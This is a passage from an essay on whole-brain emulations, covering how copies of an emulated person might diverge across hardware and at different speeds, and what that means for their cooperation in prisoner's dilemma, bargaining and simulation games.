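A technician can copy a stored file with almost no risk of error, because a file is a string of discrete symbols. The simplest protection, as *AGI and Lock-in* explains, is to keep several copies and go with the majority wherever they disagree. If each copy has one chance in 1,000 of getting a given bit wrong, the majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in a hundred million. Error-correcting codes need less storage. They add check symbols from which a computer can work out the damaged symbols, and for long files they can make the risk of error as small as one likes while multiplying the storage by only a small constant.

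Running the em is harder, because each step starts from the result of the one before and errors can build up. The remedy is to break the computation into parts, do each part several times on separate hardware, and pass on the most common result. Suppose there are *w* steps and the computer does each one *k* times. The chance that the majority is wrong at a given step falls exponentially as *k* grows, roughly as e^(−*ck*), where *c* depends on how reliable the hardware is. The chance of a mistake anywhere in the run is then at most about

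*w* × e^(−*ck*)

To hold this steady as *w* grows, *k* must grow in proportion to the logarithm of *w*. The total work is *w* times *k*, or about *w* log *w* steps instead of *w*, which is a modest increase. If three more repetitions cut the error rate tenfold, an em that runs for a million times as many steps would need only 18 more repetitions of each step.

Voting works only if the errors are independent. It won't help if a meteor hits the building, or if every chip has the same design flaw and returns the same wrong answer. It also won't make machines A and B agree, because neither is making an error and they differ only because their designers chose different ways to round.

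Even in simple addition, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and adds 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A simulated neuron that fires when its input reaches 101 would fire in the second case but not in the first. Real computers keep many more digits, but the order of addition can still change the last one, and a machine that divides the work among many processors may add the inputs in whatever order they arrive.

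B could avoid this problem by reproducing A's arithmetic digit for digit, as any general-purpose digital computer can, but it would run more slowly and lose the advantages that made the new chips worth buying. An operator who wanted cheap ems would probably let B use its own arithmetic and hope that the difference was too small to matter.

### How far one extra spike spreads

A rounding difference in the last digit will usually do nothing, but occasionally it will add or remove a spike, the brief electrical pulse that neurons use to signal to one another. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex* (2010), London, Roth and colleagues calculated from recordings in living rats that one extra spike in a neuron leads to about 28 more in the neurons it connects to. They argued that if disturbances grow like this, the exact timing of most spikes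 must be noise, and the cortex probably carries information mainly in how often neurons fire. In an earlier simulation of a million neurons by Izhikevich and Edelman (2008), one extra spike also soon changed the pattern of firing across the whole model.

Mathematicians call a system chaotic if it follows fixed rules but small errors grow so fast that nobody can predict it far ahead. *Presence of a Chaotic Region at the Sleep-Wake Transition in a Simplified Thalamocortical Circuit Model* cites several studies that found chaos in both simulated and real networks of neurons. If an em's brain is chaotic, the two Ruths will soon have different neurons firing at different moments, however small the original difference.

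In a newer experiment, reported in *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025) used light to trigger a few spikes in single neurons in the visual cortex of awake, resting mice, while monitoring 100 to 300 nearby neurons. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15 per cent of those neighbours were firing more than before, and fewer than 1 per cent were firing less. Allowing for the cells they could not see, the researchers estimate that more than 450 neurons responded. Doubling the number of triggered spikes increased the response by only about a fifth. Using the neighbours' activity, a program could identify the stimulated neuron from up to ten candidates about 60 per cent of the time, but this information faded soon after the stimulation stopped.

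The trace faded, but the brain may not have gone back to what it would otherwise have done. Ribeiro and colleagues compared averages over 100 to 150 trials for each neuron, because nobody can run the same moment again in a mouse without the extra spikes. An em's operator could run the same moment with and without them, and would see at once how long the two runs matched.

Shared experience may also keep copies similar. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from neurons in mice that were feeling objects with their whiskers. The neurons' responses to touch varied less than a random process with the same average would, and often as little as is theoretically possible. The sensory parts of the two Ruths' brains might therefore behave much alike while they read the same note. They would have less to keep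 them similar once they looked away and began to think.

### One model of cortex on two machines

The closest anyone has come to moving an em between machines is a comparison by van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network Simulation Software NEST*. They ran a model of the cortex under one square millimetre of the brain's surface, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, on two kinds of hardware. One was SpiNNaker, a computer that engineers at Manchester designed for simulating brains, and the other was ordinary computers running a program called NEST.

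NEST stored each number in 64 bits, but SpiNNaker had only 16 bits for the strength of a synapse. A typical strength of 0.0878 nanoamperes therefore became 0.0869 in some parts of the network and 0.0859 in others, 1 or 2 per cent too weak. SpiNNaker also treated the current flowing into a neuron as constant during each tenth of a millisecond, whereas NEST used an exact solution. By design, SpiNNaker can also drop a spike if the receiving processor stays busy too long.

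Van Albada and colleagues compared how often neurons fired on each machine, how regularly they fired, and how strongly the firing of pairs of neurons was correlated. They used these statistics because they did not expect the same neurons to fire at the same moments on both machines. They checked both against a more precise version of the NEST simulation and found that they could reach similar accuracy. *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* (2019), a follow-up on SpiNNaker, calls the agreement excellent for both single neurons and the network. The model has since become a standard test for such machines, according to *Building on models*, a 2025 review.

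This result is encouraging for moving ems, but the test was short and easy. Each run covered ten seconds of brain time, and the synapses could not change, so the model learned nothing. Van Albada and colleagues point out that correlations between spikes drive some kinds of learning. In a brain that learns, a small but lasting difference in those correlations could strengthen different synapses on the two machines.

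Cruder shortcuts can change how the whole network behaves. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) warn that if a simulation's time steps are too long, neurons start firing in unison when they shouldn't. Halving the step typically doubles the amount of computation, so operators have a reason to make it as long as they think is safe. They can also save memory by storing each value less precisely, and some models use 8 bits or fewer. Linssen and Koene expect different companies to balance cost and fidelity differently. They add that if an em's model depends closely on one company's chips, it may be hard to move the em to another company.

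### What has to match

A test that required identical spikes would be too strict. Two copies on different chips would probably fail it within seconds, but so would a biological brain if someone could run the same minute of its life twice, because brains are noisy. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for an emulation allows for such noise.

Many different patterns of spikes can also encode the same memory. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* describes a simulated network of neurons that holds a memory after its input has stopped. The neurons follow fixed rules and receive no noise during that time, yet their spikes look random and come at different times on each trial. A disturbance can therefore replace one pattern with another without changing the memory.

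Requiring only that firing statistics match would be too lenient. The model that van Albada and colleagues used has realistic numbers of connections between each type of neuron, but it connects individual neurons at random, so it resembles cortex in general rather than any particular person's. Two people with different memories and loyalties could have cortices whose neurons fire equally often and equally irregularly, so comparing these statistics would not reveal that a technician had loaded the wrong person.

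It is also unclear which statistics matter. London and colleagues favour firing rates, but *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns in cortical networks in vivo* (2021) calls the question open and cites experiments in which precise spike times carried information that spike counts did not. The more the brain relies on precise timing, the more a difference in hardware could affect what an em thinks.

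For cooperation, only the copies' choices need to match. Cooper and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing exact copies, which have all the same observations, from "decision theoretic copies", which act alike in every relevant situation. Ruth has only two options, so very different patterns of activity can lead her to press the same button. Stray spikes are unlikely to change her choice if she has a firm view about cooperating with her copy, but if she is torn, a small difference could lead the two copies to choose differently.

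An experiment on mice gives a rough idea of how small that difference might be. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues trained mice to respond when light activated a few neurons in their cortex. The mice began to notice at about 14 neurons and stopped improving at about 37. They were trying to detect a signal, whereas Ruth would be weighing reasons, so the numbers may not apply to her. But they suggest that activity in a few dozen cells can sometimes determine what an animal does.

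### How likely a match has to be

Let *q* be the match probability, the chance that the other copy makes the same choice as oneself. Let *R* be what each copy gets if both cooperate and *P* what each gets if both defect. A lone defector gets *T* and a lone cooperator gets *S*. A copy that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) expects

cooperate: *qR* + (1 − *q*)*S*

defect: *qP* + (1 − *q*)*T*

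Cooperating is better if *q*(*R* − *P*) is greater than (1 − *q*)(*T* − *S*), which is the same as

*q* > (*T* − *S*) / ((*T* − *S*) + (*R* − *P*))

In Ruth's game, *T* is 4, *S* is 0, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, so the threshold is 4/(4 + 2), or ⅔.

Now suppose that the copy on B has a fault that makes her choose at random one time in five. Cooper and colleagues use the same numbers in an example about an agent whose medication sometimes confuses her. If a sound Ruth would cooperate with probability *p*, the faulty copy cooperates with probability

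0.8*p* + 0.2 × ½ = 0.8*p* + 0.1

When Ruth is sure to cooperate, the faulty copy cooperates nine times in ten, and when Ruth is sure to defect, the faulty copy defects nine times in ten. So *q* is 0.9, even though the fault strikes one time in five, because half of the random choices match by luck. The Ruth on A therefore expects

cooperate: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

defect: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

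and under EDT she cooperates. The fault costs her 0.3 hours compared with playing an exact copy. Oddly, the faulty copy gains from it. She gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.1 hours on average, because her random choices sometimes make her a lone defector.

On these payoffs, Ruth should cooperate even if her copy is quite unreliable. If the copy chooses at random with probability *f*, then *q* is 1 − *f*/2, which stays above the threshold of ⅔ as long as *f* is below ⅔. But the threshold rises with the reward for defecting alone. That reward made no difference with exact copies, since neither could collect it. With the faulty copy, whose *q* is 0.9, Ruth should still cooperate if a lone defector gets 10 hours, because the threshold is then 10/12, or about 0.83. Above 18 hours the threshold passes 0.9, and she should defect.

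None of this affects an em who follows causal decision theory (CDT). On the original payoffs, whatever *q* is, she defects if she wants hours only for herself and cooperates if she values her copy's hours as much as her own. Cooperation based on affection therefore survives faulty copying better than cooperation based on the match, if the faults leave the affection intact.

Functional decision theory also recommends cooperating if the fault only scrambles the result of Ruth's reasoning now and then. If the fault changes the reasoning itself, the theory gives no definite answer, because there is no agreed way to tell whether two similar programs compute the same function.

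### Why the match probability is hard to know

The example gave the size of the fault as a probability, but we wouldn't know that probability for a real fault. Suppose copying a human brain deleted one neuron in every 100,000 at random, or about 860,000 neurons. Nobody knows how to calculate from this figure how often the damaged copy would agree with the original about anything, let alone about whether to trust herself. Many small faults might also do more harm together than separately. Linssen and Koene compare them to the hundreds of genetic variants associated with intelligence, each with a tiny effect.

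Counting how often two copies have matched in the past can be a misleading alternative. Suppose that copies of Ruth cooperate nine times in ten out of habit, and that their lapses are independent. Two of them will make the same choice 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), well above ⅔. Yet Ruth can't infer anything about the other copy's choice from her own, because the other copy is 90 per cent likely to cooperate whatever she does. She expects 2.7 hours from cooperating and 3.7 from defecting, so she should defect even according to EDT.

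The formula for the threshold applies only if a match is equally likely whichever button Ruth presses. More generally, let *a* be the chance that the other copy cooperates if Ruth does, and *b* the chance that it cooperates if she defects. Cooperating is worth 3*a* to her and defecting is worth 1 + 3*b*, so she should cooperate if *a* − *b* is more than ⅓. For the copy that errs one time in five, the difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For the copies with the habit, it is zero. A record of past games can show how often copies cooperate, but if Ruth has nearly always cooperated, it will contain little evidence about what happens when she defects.

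Her estimate also affects the result. If both copies conclude that *q* is only 0.5, both defect, so their choices match. Ruth might notice that the other copy is making the same estimate for the same reasons, and decide that her figure was too low. This resembles Armstrong's self-confirming linkings, but it works only if the difference between the machines does not affect this reasoning. It could fail, for example, if a fault made one copy slightly more suspicious than the other.

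How often two copies agree will also vary with the decision. They may agree every time about whether to accept a bribe but only half the time about what to have for lunch. Ruth can often tell whether she is torn, and that may be her best guide to whether the copy on B would agree with her. If she thought for a long time and the arguments seemed finely balanced, the copy could well have decided differently.

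### Quantum states that nobody can copy

Everything so far has assumed that a computer file can hold whatever matters about a brain. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) explores the possibility that it cannot. His starting point is the no-cloning theorem, which says that no physical procedure can take a system in an unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that state. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, has a state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the numbers α and β determine the odds of each result when someone measures it. A device that copied this state onto a blank qubit would have to produce

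α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩

The coefficients here are squares and products of α and β, but quantum mechanics allows only changes that are linear in α and β. Measuring the qubit first doesn't help, because a measurement yields a single bit and destroys the rest of the information.

Aaronson considers the evidence overwhelming that the brain stores and processes information classically. He does not think it is a quantum computer, because it is too warm and wet for delicate quantum states to last. But he suggests that chaos in the brain might amplify tiny quantum events. A single photon could disturb an electron, which nudges the molecules near a channel in a neuron's membrane. The channel could then open and make the neuron fire, and so on until the person chooses differently.

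Ordinary quantum randomness would not be enough for his purpose, because a machine could still give the right odds for each choice. He therefore imagines "freebits", qubits whose states go back to the beginning of the universe and have left no large-scale trace that someone could have measured along the way, so nobody could learn even the odds. If freebits influence people's choices, nobody could build a machine that predicts a person or serves as a second instance of her. Teleportation, the only quantum method that transfers an unknown state exactly, destroys the original, so a mind that depended on such states could at most be moved, not copied.

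Aaronson is sceptical of this picture and claims only that it is coherent and that science could refute it. It would fail if no such qubits reach the brain. One possible source is the faint radiation left over from the early universe, but he notes that someone deep in a mine would be shielded from it and presumably would not lose her freedom. The picture also depends on how quickly the brain amplifies small events, and on whether a photon could alter a choice without leaving other traces that a predictor could measure.

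One reply is that brains are hard to copy for so many ordinary reasons that there is no need to invoke quantum mechanics. Aaronson answers that enthusiasts can always imagine a technology, such as scanning robots the size of molecules, that overcomes a practical obstacle, so only a law of physics would prevent copying. The neuroscientist Haim Sompolinsky, whom he quotes, doubts that microscopic fluctuations play any part in thought but says nobody can yet rule out that quantum events leave some choices undetermined. *AGI and Lock-in* takes the more common view that quantum phenomena do not seem to matter much in human cognition.

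Aaronson's picture, if true, would be an obstacle to scanning a biological brain, but not to copying an em. Once Ruth exists as a file, everything in it is classical information, and a technician can copy it any number of times. Aaronson accepts this, and suggests that deleting the last copy of an em would be as bad as murder, but deleting one of several would be more like damaging property. If he is right about brains, the biological Ruth might choose differently from her em in ways nobody could foresee, but two ems of Ruth could still match each other perfectly.

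### Whether the copy on the new chips is conscious

Some theories imply that B might run Ruth's mind perfectly without producing any conscious experience. According to neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole, regardless of what the system computes. In an ordinary chip, each component responds to only a few others at a time. On this theory, an em on such a chip would have little or no consciousness, though a brain-like machine running the same program might have a great deal.

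This would not affect what the em decides, because its program and state determine which button it presses, and the theory does not imply that either would change. The copy on B would still insist that she was conscious, for the same reasons and in the same words as the copy on A. A belief about consciousness could affect the decision, though. If Ruth thinks that nobody on B can enjoy an hour off, she may stop caring whether B gets one, and if she thinks that only A's hardware supports experience, she may feel sure that she is on A. But both files contain that belief, so the copy on B would feel equally sure that she is on A.

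### Testing an em's fidelity

In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still found no standard criteria for judging brain emulations. They want emulations tested on how they behave in a body and how they respond to deliberate disturbances, as well as on how well they predict neural activity. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, separate from whether a model counts as an emulation at all.

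Linssen and Koene propose two sets of tests. The first compares the em's network activity with that of the original brain, using measures such as how often neurons fire, how regularly they fire and how they respond to stimuli. The second compares the em with the person. It includes the Stroop test, which involves naming the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in green. Other tests measure planning, memory, language, dexterity and social understanding, and some would ask for memories that only the person has. The em should match the person's profile of results rather than score higher, so if the person had dyslexia, the em should have it too.

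They regard passing such a battery of tests as necessary but not sufficient. Nobody knows how close the scores must be, or which tests measure the same thing. Becoming an em might also change someone's wishes and personality for reasons other than faulty hardware, so they suggest testing her as soon as she wakes.

Moving an em between machines is easier to test than making one from a brain, because the operator can start both versions from the same file and give them the same experiences. Linssen and Koene recommend running variants with different precision or different time steps and comparing their results. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how a digital person could be tested in thousands of separate conversations, some stressful and some relaxing, under simulated drugs, and over years in different surroundings.

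None of the standard tests in the battery measures whether someone would betray her own copy, so a tester would have to stage the game to find out. A hundred runs would be plenty to tell a match probability of 0.9 from one of ⅔. To avoid being misled by a shared habit, she could give both copies a good argument for defecting before some runs and a good argument for cooperating before others, and see whether they change their minds together. Rare failures are harder to rule out. Even if the copies matched in all of 300 independent runs, she could be only about 95 per cent confident that they would differ less than once in a hundred. Ems who suspect a test may also behave better in it than they would elsewhere.

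## An em is run a thousand times faster

Suppose that machine B has no faults and rounds numbers exactly as machine A does, but takes each step a thousand times as fast. The technician starts one copy of Ruth on each. Hanson calls the em on B a kilo-em because it runs at 1,000 times human speed. Both copies start with the same program, memories and values, but while the Ruth on A lives through ten minutes, the Ruth on B lives through about a week.

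| Physical time | Subjective time for a kilo-em |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes |
| 1 hour | 42 days |
| 1 day | 2.7 years |
| 30 days | 82 years |

### When speed makes no difference

A digital em's update rule doesn't include how long a step takes in physical time. If each step stands for a tenth of a millisecond of Ruth's life, machine A takes 10,000 steps a second and machine B takes 10 million. As long as each step receives the same input on both machines, B goes through the same states as A and reaches each one sooner.

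The same is true of machines that have no steps. The BrainScaleS computers at Heidelberg University represent each neuron by a small electrical circuit, whose voltage rises and falls as the voltage across a neuron's membrane does. *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) gives the equations for these circuits. Without the terms for spikes and fatigue, the main one is

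*C* × d*V*/d*t* = *g*(*V*₀ − *V*) + *I*

where *V* is the voltage, *V*₀ its resting value, *C* the charge that the membrane stores per volt, *g* how easily charge leaks away, and *I* the incoming current. After a disturbance, the voltage returns to rest over a period of about *C*/*g*, which is called the time constant. If engineers make *C*/*g* a thousand times shorter, and the incoming current goes through the same ups and downs a thousand times as fast, the voltage traces the same curve in a thousandth of the time.

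Running an em a thousand times faster works only if everything speeds up together. Neurons gradually tire as they keep firing, and the circuits have a separate time constant for this. A biological neuron's membrane might settle in 10 milliseconds, and the neuron might tire over 100 milliseconds. In a kilo-em, these times should be 10 and 100 microseconds. If engineers could reduce the second only to 1,000 microseconds, the neuron would tire as slowly, in the em's own time, as a biological neuron that took a second. The em would then be a slightly different person as well as a faster one. The delays between neurons, the time synapses take to strengthen, and the time events take in the em's virtual surroundings must also shrink in proportion.

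If Ruth's brain runs a thousand times faster but her surroundings do not, her program is unchanged but its inputs arrive too slowly. The note orchestras tune to, at 440 vibrations a second, would reach her through a microphone as about one vibration every two seconds, far too slow to hear. Engineers sometimes want such a mismatch. *Real-time processing of analog signals on accelerated neuromorphic hardware* (2026) describes feeding live signals to a sped-up BrainScaleS network so that it can locate a sound by the tiny difference in when it reaches two sensors. The extra speed gives the network the precision it needs for this, and might in future let engineers apply the brain's methods to events too brief for a brain to process.

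### How fast hardware runs neurons now

Researchers usually test speed on the model of a square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons, that van Albada and colleagues ran on two kinds of machine. When the model came out in 2014, a computer needed several minutes to simulate one second of activity, according to *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025). SpiNNaker matched biological speed in 2019, and a cluster of 35 reprogrammable chips reached 20 times that speed in 2023. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) set the current record of 22.7 times biological speed with four processors designed for machine learning (*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*).

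These machines spend most of their time moving data. For every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, the processors must exchange data on which neurons have fired. When Schöfmann and colleagues used eight processors instead of four, the speed fell to 15.6 times natural speed at best. They report that modellers hope for 100 times, partly because some kinds of learning take hours or days. Zanichelli and colleagues also name memory and the links between processors as the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as this patch of cortex. The Fudan simulation of 86 billion neurons ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so running even that crude model as a kilo-em would take a machine 120,000 times as fast.

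BrainScaleS is much faster because every neuron has its own circuit and all the circuits work at once. The older version, BrainScaleS-1, typically runs 10,000 times faster than biology, however large the network. Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues ran an adapted version of the cortex model for a year of its own time in 53 minutes, as reported in *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024). At the end, its neurons still fired at about the same rates as in a conventional simulation.

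But that year is weak evidence about ems. To fit the model onto the hardware, Schmidt and colleagues reduced it to 7,712 neurons and lengthened some of its time constants. They also could not make individual neurons behave identically to the originals. The model's synapses were fixed, so it learned nothing and had little opportunity to change.

The newer BrainScaleS-2 runs about 1,000 times faster than biology, which is kilo-em speed, but has only 512 neurons on each chip. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that the full cortex model would need more than 2,000 chips. In *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025) found that a spike takes 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to get from one chip to another. At a thousandfold speed-up, that delay is about a millisecond of brain time, roughly a tenth of a typical membrane's time constant. At a ten-thousandfold speed-up, it would be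 as long as the time constant, and neurons on different chips would affect one another too late. Ilmberger and Schemmel suggest running the chips more slowly for networks in which the delay causes problems.

Analogue circuits also vary slightly from one to the next, even after calibration. Two copies of Ruth on such hardware would have the same settings but somewhat different neurons. The machines that come closest to kilo-em speed are therefore a poor choice when copies must match exactly.

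### One fast em or a thousand slow ones

Hanson expects much higher speeds to be possible. In *Scales*, a chapter of his book, he notes that nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, one million to 300 million times faster. Neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a computer needed 10,000 such switches to work out whether a neuron fires, it could run an em about a million times faster than a human. This estimate depends heavily on that assumption and on his proviso that energy and cooling are cheap.

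On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he adds that beyond roughly that speed, the cost of running an em would rise more steeply than its speed. The cost of a very slow em would not fall in proportion to its speed, because somebody would still have to pay to store it.

If cost is proportional to speed, running one kilo-em for a month costs the same as running a thousand copies at human speed, and yields the same 82 years of thought. Hanson suggests using one fast em instead of several slower ones when tasks need close coordination, even though it will lose time switching between tasks and be less specialised in each. An employer who feared that a thousand copies of Ruth would betray one another could hire a single fast Ruth instead. But she would be 82 years older at the end of the month, with whatever changes that brings, while each of the thousand copies would be only a month older.

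### What does not speed up

Some kilo-ems might have physical bodies. Shorter limbs naturally swing faster, so Hanson argues that a faster em would find a proportionally smaller body natural to control. A person 1.7 metres tall would shrink to 1.7 millimetres, which he rounds to two in the book's *Introduction*.

Even then, gravity would be a thousand times weaker for a kilo-em, measured in her own lengths and seconds. If she dropped a cup from waist height, which for her is one millimetre, it would take 14 milliseconds to land, or 14 seconds of her time. Her experience can match a human-speed em's only in virtual reality, which can run at any speed and give her normal gravity. Hanson expects most ems to live and work there anyway.

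Virtual reality cannot shorten the delay between distant computers. Hanson's rule is that ems can meet comfortably if signals take less time than their reactions, and he calculates that kilo-ems must therefore be within 15 kilometres of each other. The figure follows if human reactions take about a tenth of a second. For a kilo-em, that is a tenth of a millisecond of physical time, in which light travels 30 kilometres. The signal has to go there and back, so the two can be at most 15 kilometres apart:

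distance = (speed of light × tolerable delay) / (2 × speed-up)

By the same rule, two ems at human speed could be 15,000 kilometres apart, most of the way to the other side of the Earth. Overcoming Bias' *Henson On Ems* discusses a proposal by Keith Henson in which ems run a million times faster than humans and tolerate a delay of two subjective seconds. The formula then gives 300 metres, the radius he chose for their settlements.

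Real networks would be slower. Light in optical fibre travels at about 70 per cent of its speed in a vacuum, which cuts the 15 kilometres to between 10 and 11. Switches and detours add further delay. An article in ACM Queue gives the round trip between the University of Pennsylvania and Stanford as about 88 milliseconds, of which light spends only 38 in the fibre. Two ems at human speed would hardly notice such a delay, but kilo-ems would wait nearly a minute and a half for each reply.

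People who think at human speed are slower still. If the Ruth on A takes two seconds to answer a question, the Ruth on B experiences a 33-minute wait, and if A sleeps for eight hours, B waits eleven months. Hanson suggests that the slower em move temporarily to faster hardware, which a biological human can't do.

### The same deadline and the same threat

If the two Ruths play the prisoner's dilemma with a physical deadline of one hour, the em on A has an hour to think and the em on B has 42 days. Suppose Ruth is drawn to cooperating at first, but accepts the causalist's case for defecting after about a week of reflection. Then the em on A will cooperate and the em on B will defect. They still have the same policy, because each would have done what the other did if she had had the same amount of time to think.

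Speed can also undo cooperation that rests on threats. The following example is only an illustration, with simple numbers. Instead of playing once, two selfish ems who follow causal decision theory play Ruth's game every 30 days without end. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a strategy for such games called grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. Let δ be the weight that an em gives to a reward in the next round compared with the same reward now. If both keep cooperating, the whole series is worth

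3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A player who defects gets 4 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth

4 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ, which means that δ must be at least ⅓.

Suppose each em discounts the future by 3 per cent per subjective year, so that a reward a year away counts for 0.97 of the same reward now. At human speed, a month's wait hardly reduces a reward's value. For an em running a thousand times faster, the same month lasts about 82 subjective years, so a reward at the end of it counts for only about 0.08 (0.97^82) of the same reward now.

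| | Subjective time between rounds | δ | Cooperating for ever is worth | Defecting now is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed, a round every 30 days | 30 days | 0.9975 | about 1,200 | about 403 |
| Kilo-em, a round every 30 days | 82 years | 0.08 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Kilo-em, a round every 43 minutes | 30 days | 0.9975 | about 1,200 | about 403 |

The kilo-em has the same values she had at human speed, including her impatience, but a punishment that starts in 82 subjective years no longer deters her. With monthly rounds, the threat works only on ems that run less than about 440 times faster than a human. A patient partner doesn't help, because a human-speed em can foresee that the kilo-em will defect, and so defects too. But two kilo-ems who deal with each other at their own pace, with a round every 43 minutes, are in the same position as two humans who meet monthly.

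The example works only if the em discounts the future by her own time. If she cares less about the future because her city might be destroyed, and that risk grows with physical time, speeding her up makes no difference. She could also pause between rounds and experience no wait, if the game is all she has to do.

Growing stakes might strengthen the threat, but not enough to stop a kilo-em from defecting. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson estimated that an em economy would double about once a month. If the payoffs also doubled every round, the weight on the next round would rise from 0.08 to only 0.16.

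None of this matters to exact copies who cooperate because they expect to choose alike, since they need no threats and would cooperate even in a single round. But a fast copy and a slow one soon stop being exact copies, so the pair that has the most difficulty threatening each other can also rely less on choosing alike.

### When the fast copy knows first

In the game with the one-hour deadline, the Ruth on B may be able to predict A's choice without any special equipment. Suppose that both spend their first subjective hour in identical virtual rooms, thinking about the same question, and that neither knows her speed until the hour is over. B finishes that hour after 3.6 physical seconds. A needs another 59 minutes and 56 seconds to finish the same thoughts and press a button, so B can predict A's choice by remembering her own decision.

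If B remembers deciding to cooperate, she knows that A will cooperate, and can get 4 hours by defecting. Evidential decision theory gives B no reason to cooperate, because her choice provides no new evidence about A's. B's memory is like the postal worker's news in Oesterheld's example, except that only one player receives it. A can work this out during her hour, and if she thinks she may be the slow copy, she has a reason to defect. If she decides to defect, B remembers that decision, both defect, and each gets 1 hour.

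After their experiences diverge, B needs more than her memory. She would have to start another em from A's current file, give it everything A will see, and run it fast enough that an hour of A's life again takes 3.6 seconds. A can't do the same to B, because an hour of B's thinking would take 42 days on A's machine. A can protect herself by keeping her file private, although a copy made from the same file last week already has most of what is in it. Hanson expects most ems to guard their files closely, if only for fear of theft.

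Simulation can benefit both parties instead of letting one exploit the other. Suppose B can lend A two hours of computer time, which A can turn into ten hours of leisure. A can then return three hours and keep seven, or keep all ten. Without simulation, B has no reason to trust a selfish A, so B keeps the two hours and A gets nothing. If B can simulate A, B lends only if the simulated A returns the three hours. A then gets seven hours if her policy is to return them and nothing if her policy is to keep everything. When A returns them, B ends up with three hours instead of two.

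Being predictable helps A in the loan game but hurts A in the prisoner's dilemma. B's best response is to lend if she sees that A would repay, but to defect if she sees that A would cooperate.

Even in the loan game, A gets the loan only if she really would repay it. Under causal decision theory, an A who is sure she is real keeps all the money once the loan has arrived, and B, seeing this in the simulation, never makes the loan. Under functional decision theory, A repays because the simulation computes the same function as she does. A causal A might also repay if she could not tell whether she was the simulation, as in Newcomb's problem. If she thought it equally likely that she was real or simulated, she would have to value each of the real A's hours at more than 3/7 of one of her own.

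### Programs that copy the other player

B could make simulation safe for A by giving up the option to exploit what she learns. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then makes its own player's choice. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only with an identical program. It would work for two Ruths who both submitted it, but a version that compared the ems themselves would fail almost at once, because their memories differ once they have different experiences.

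Another program, which Oesterheld proposed in 2019, is more robust. It cooperates outright with a probability of 1 per cent, and otherwise simulates the other player's program and does whatever that program does. The 1 per cent chance prevents an endless regress in which each program simulates the other. When two such programs meet, each run has one chance in a hundred of ending the chain, so the chain lasts about 100 runs on average and always ends in cooperation. Against an opponent who always defects, the program loses almost nothing. That opponent gets 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03 hours on average, and would have got 3 by cooperating.

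The length of the chain matters if each run is an hour of an em's thinking instead of a few lines of code. A hundred such hours take four days at human speed but six minutes on B's machine, so B can adopt such a rule when A doesn't have time to.

B benefits from adopting the rule if A can check it. A then cooperates, and both get 3. Without the rule, she expects B to exploit her, so she defects and both get 1. A cannot follow 42 days of B's reasoning in an hour, but she can read a short program. She needs to know that the program controls B's button and that B cannot replace it during the many subjective days before the deadline.

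### Races to commit first

Speed gives B another advantage if she can bind herself before A has had time to think. Suppose the two must divide ten hours of time off. Each names the number of hours she wants, and if the two numbers add up to more than ten, neither gets anything. If B irrevocably demands seven and A learns of it, A's best reply is to ask for three. A would have liked to commit to seven first, but B has about 17 minutes to think and act for every second A has.

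Decision theorists call such a contest a commitment race. The players may commit too early, before they have considered what the other might do. If each binds herself to demand seven without knowing that the other has done the same, they both get nothing. This is a particular risk for copies, because both of their files contain whatever makes Ruth want to commit early.

The ability to simulate the other player can be a weakness in this game. If A insists on nine hours whatever happens, a B who simulates A will see that and can then do no better than ask for one, so A's insistence works because B simulates her. B would have done better to commit to refusing any unfair division before simulating A. If A had foreseen that commitment, she would have had no reason to insist on nine. So the fast em gains most from moving first, and may lose if she learns the other player's strategy before committing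 to her own, at least when the other player knows that she will look.

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a calmer alternative, which they compare to nuclear disarmament. The players take turns giving up some of their options, and each checks the other's latest step before taking her own. This doesn't always lead to a good outcome, and between ems of different speeds it would be tedious for the faster one. If A needed a minute to check each step, B would experience each wait as nearly 17 hours.

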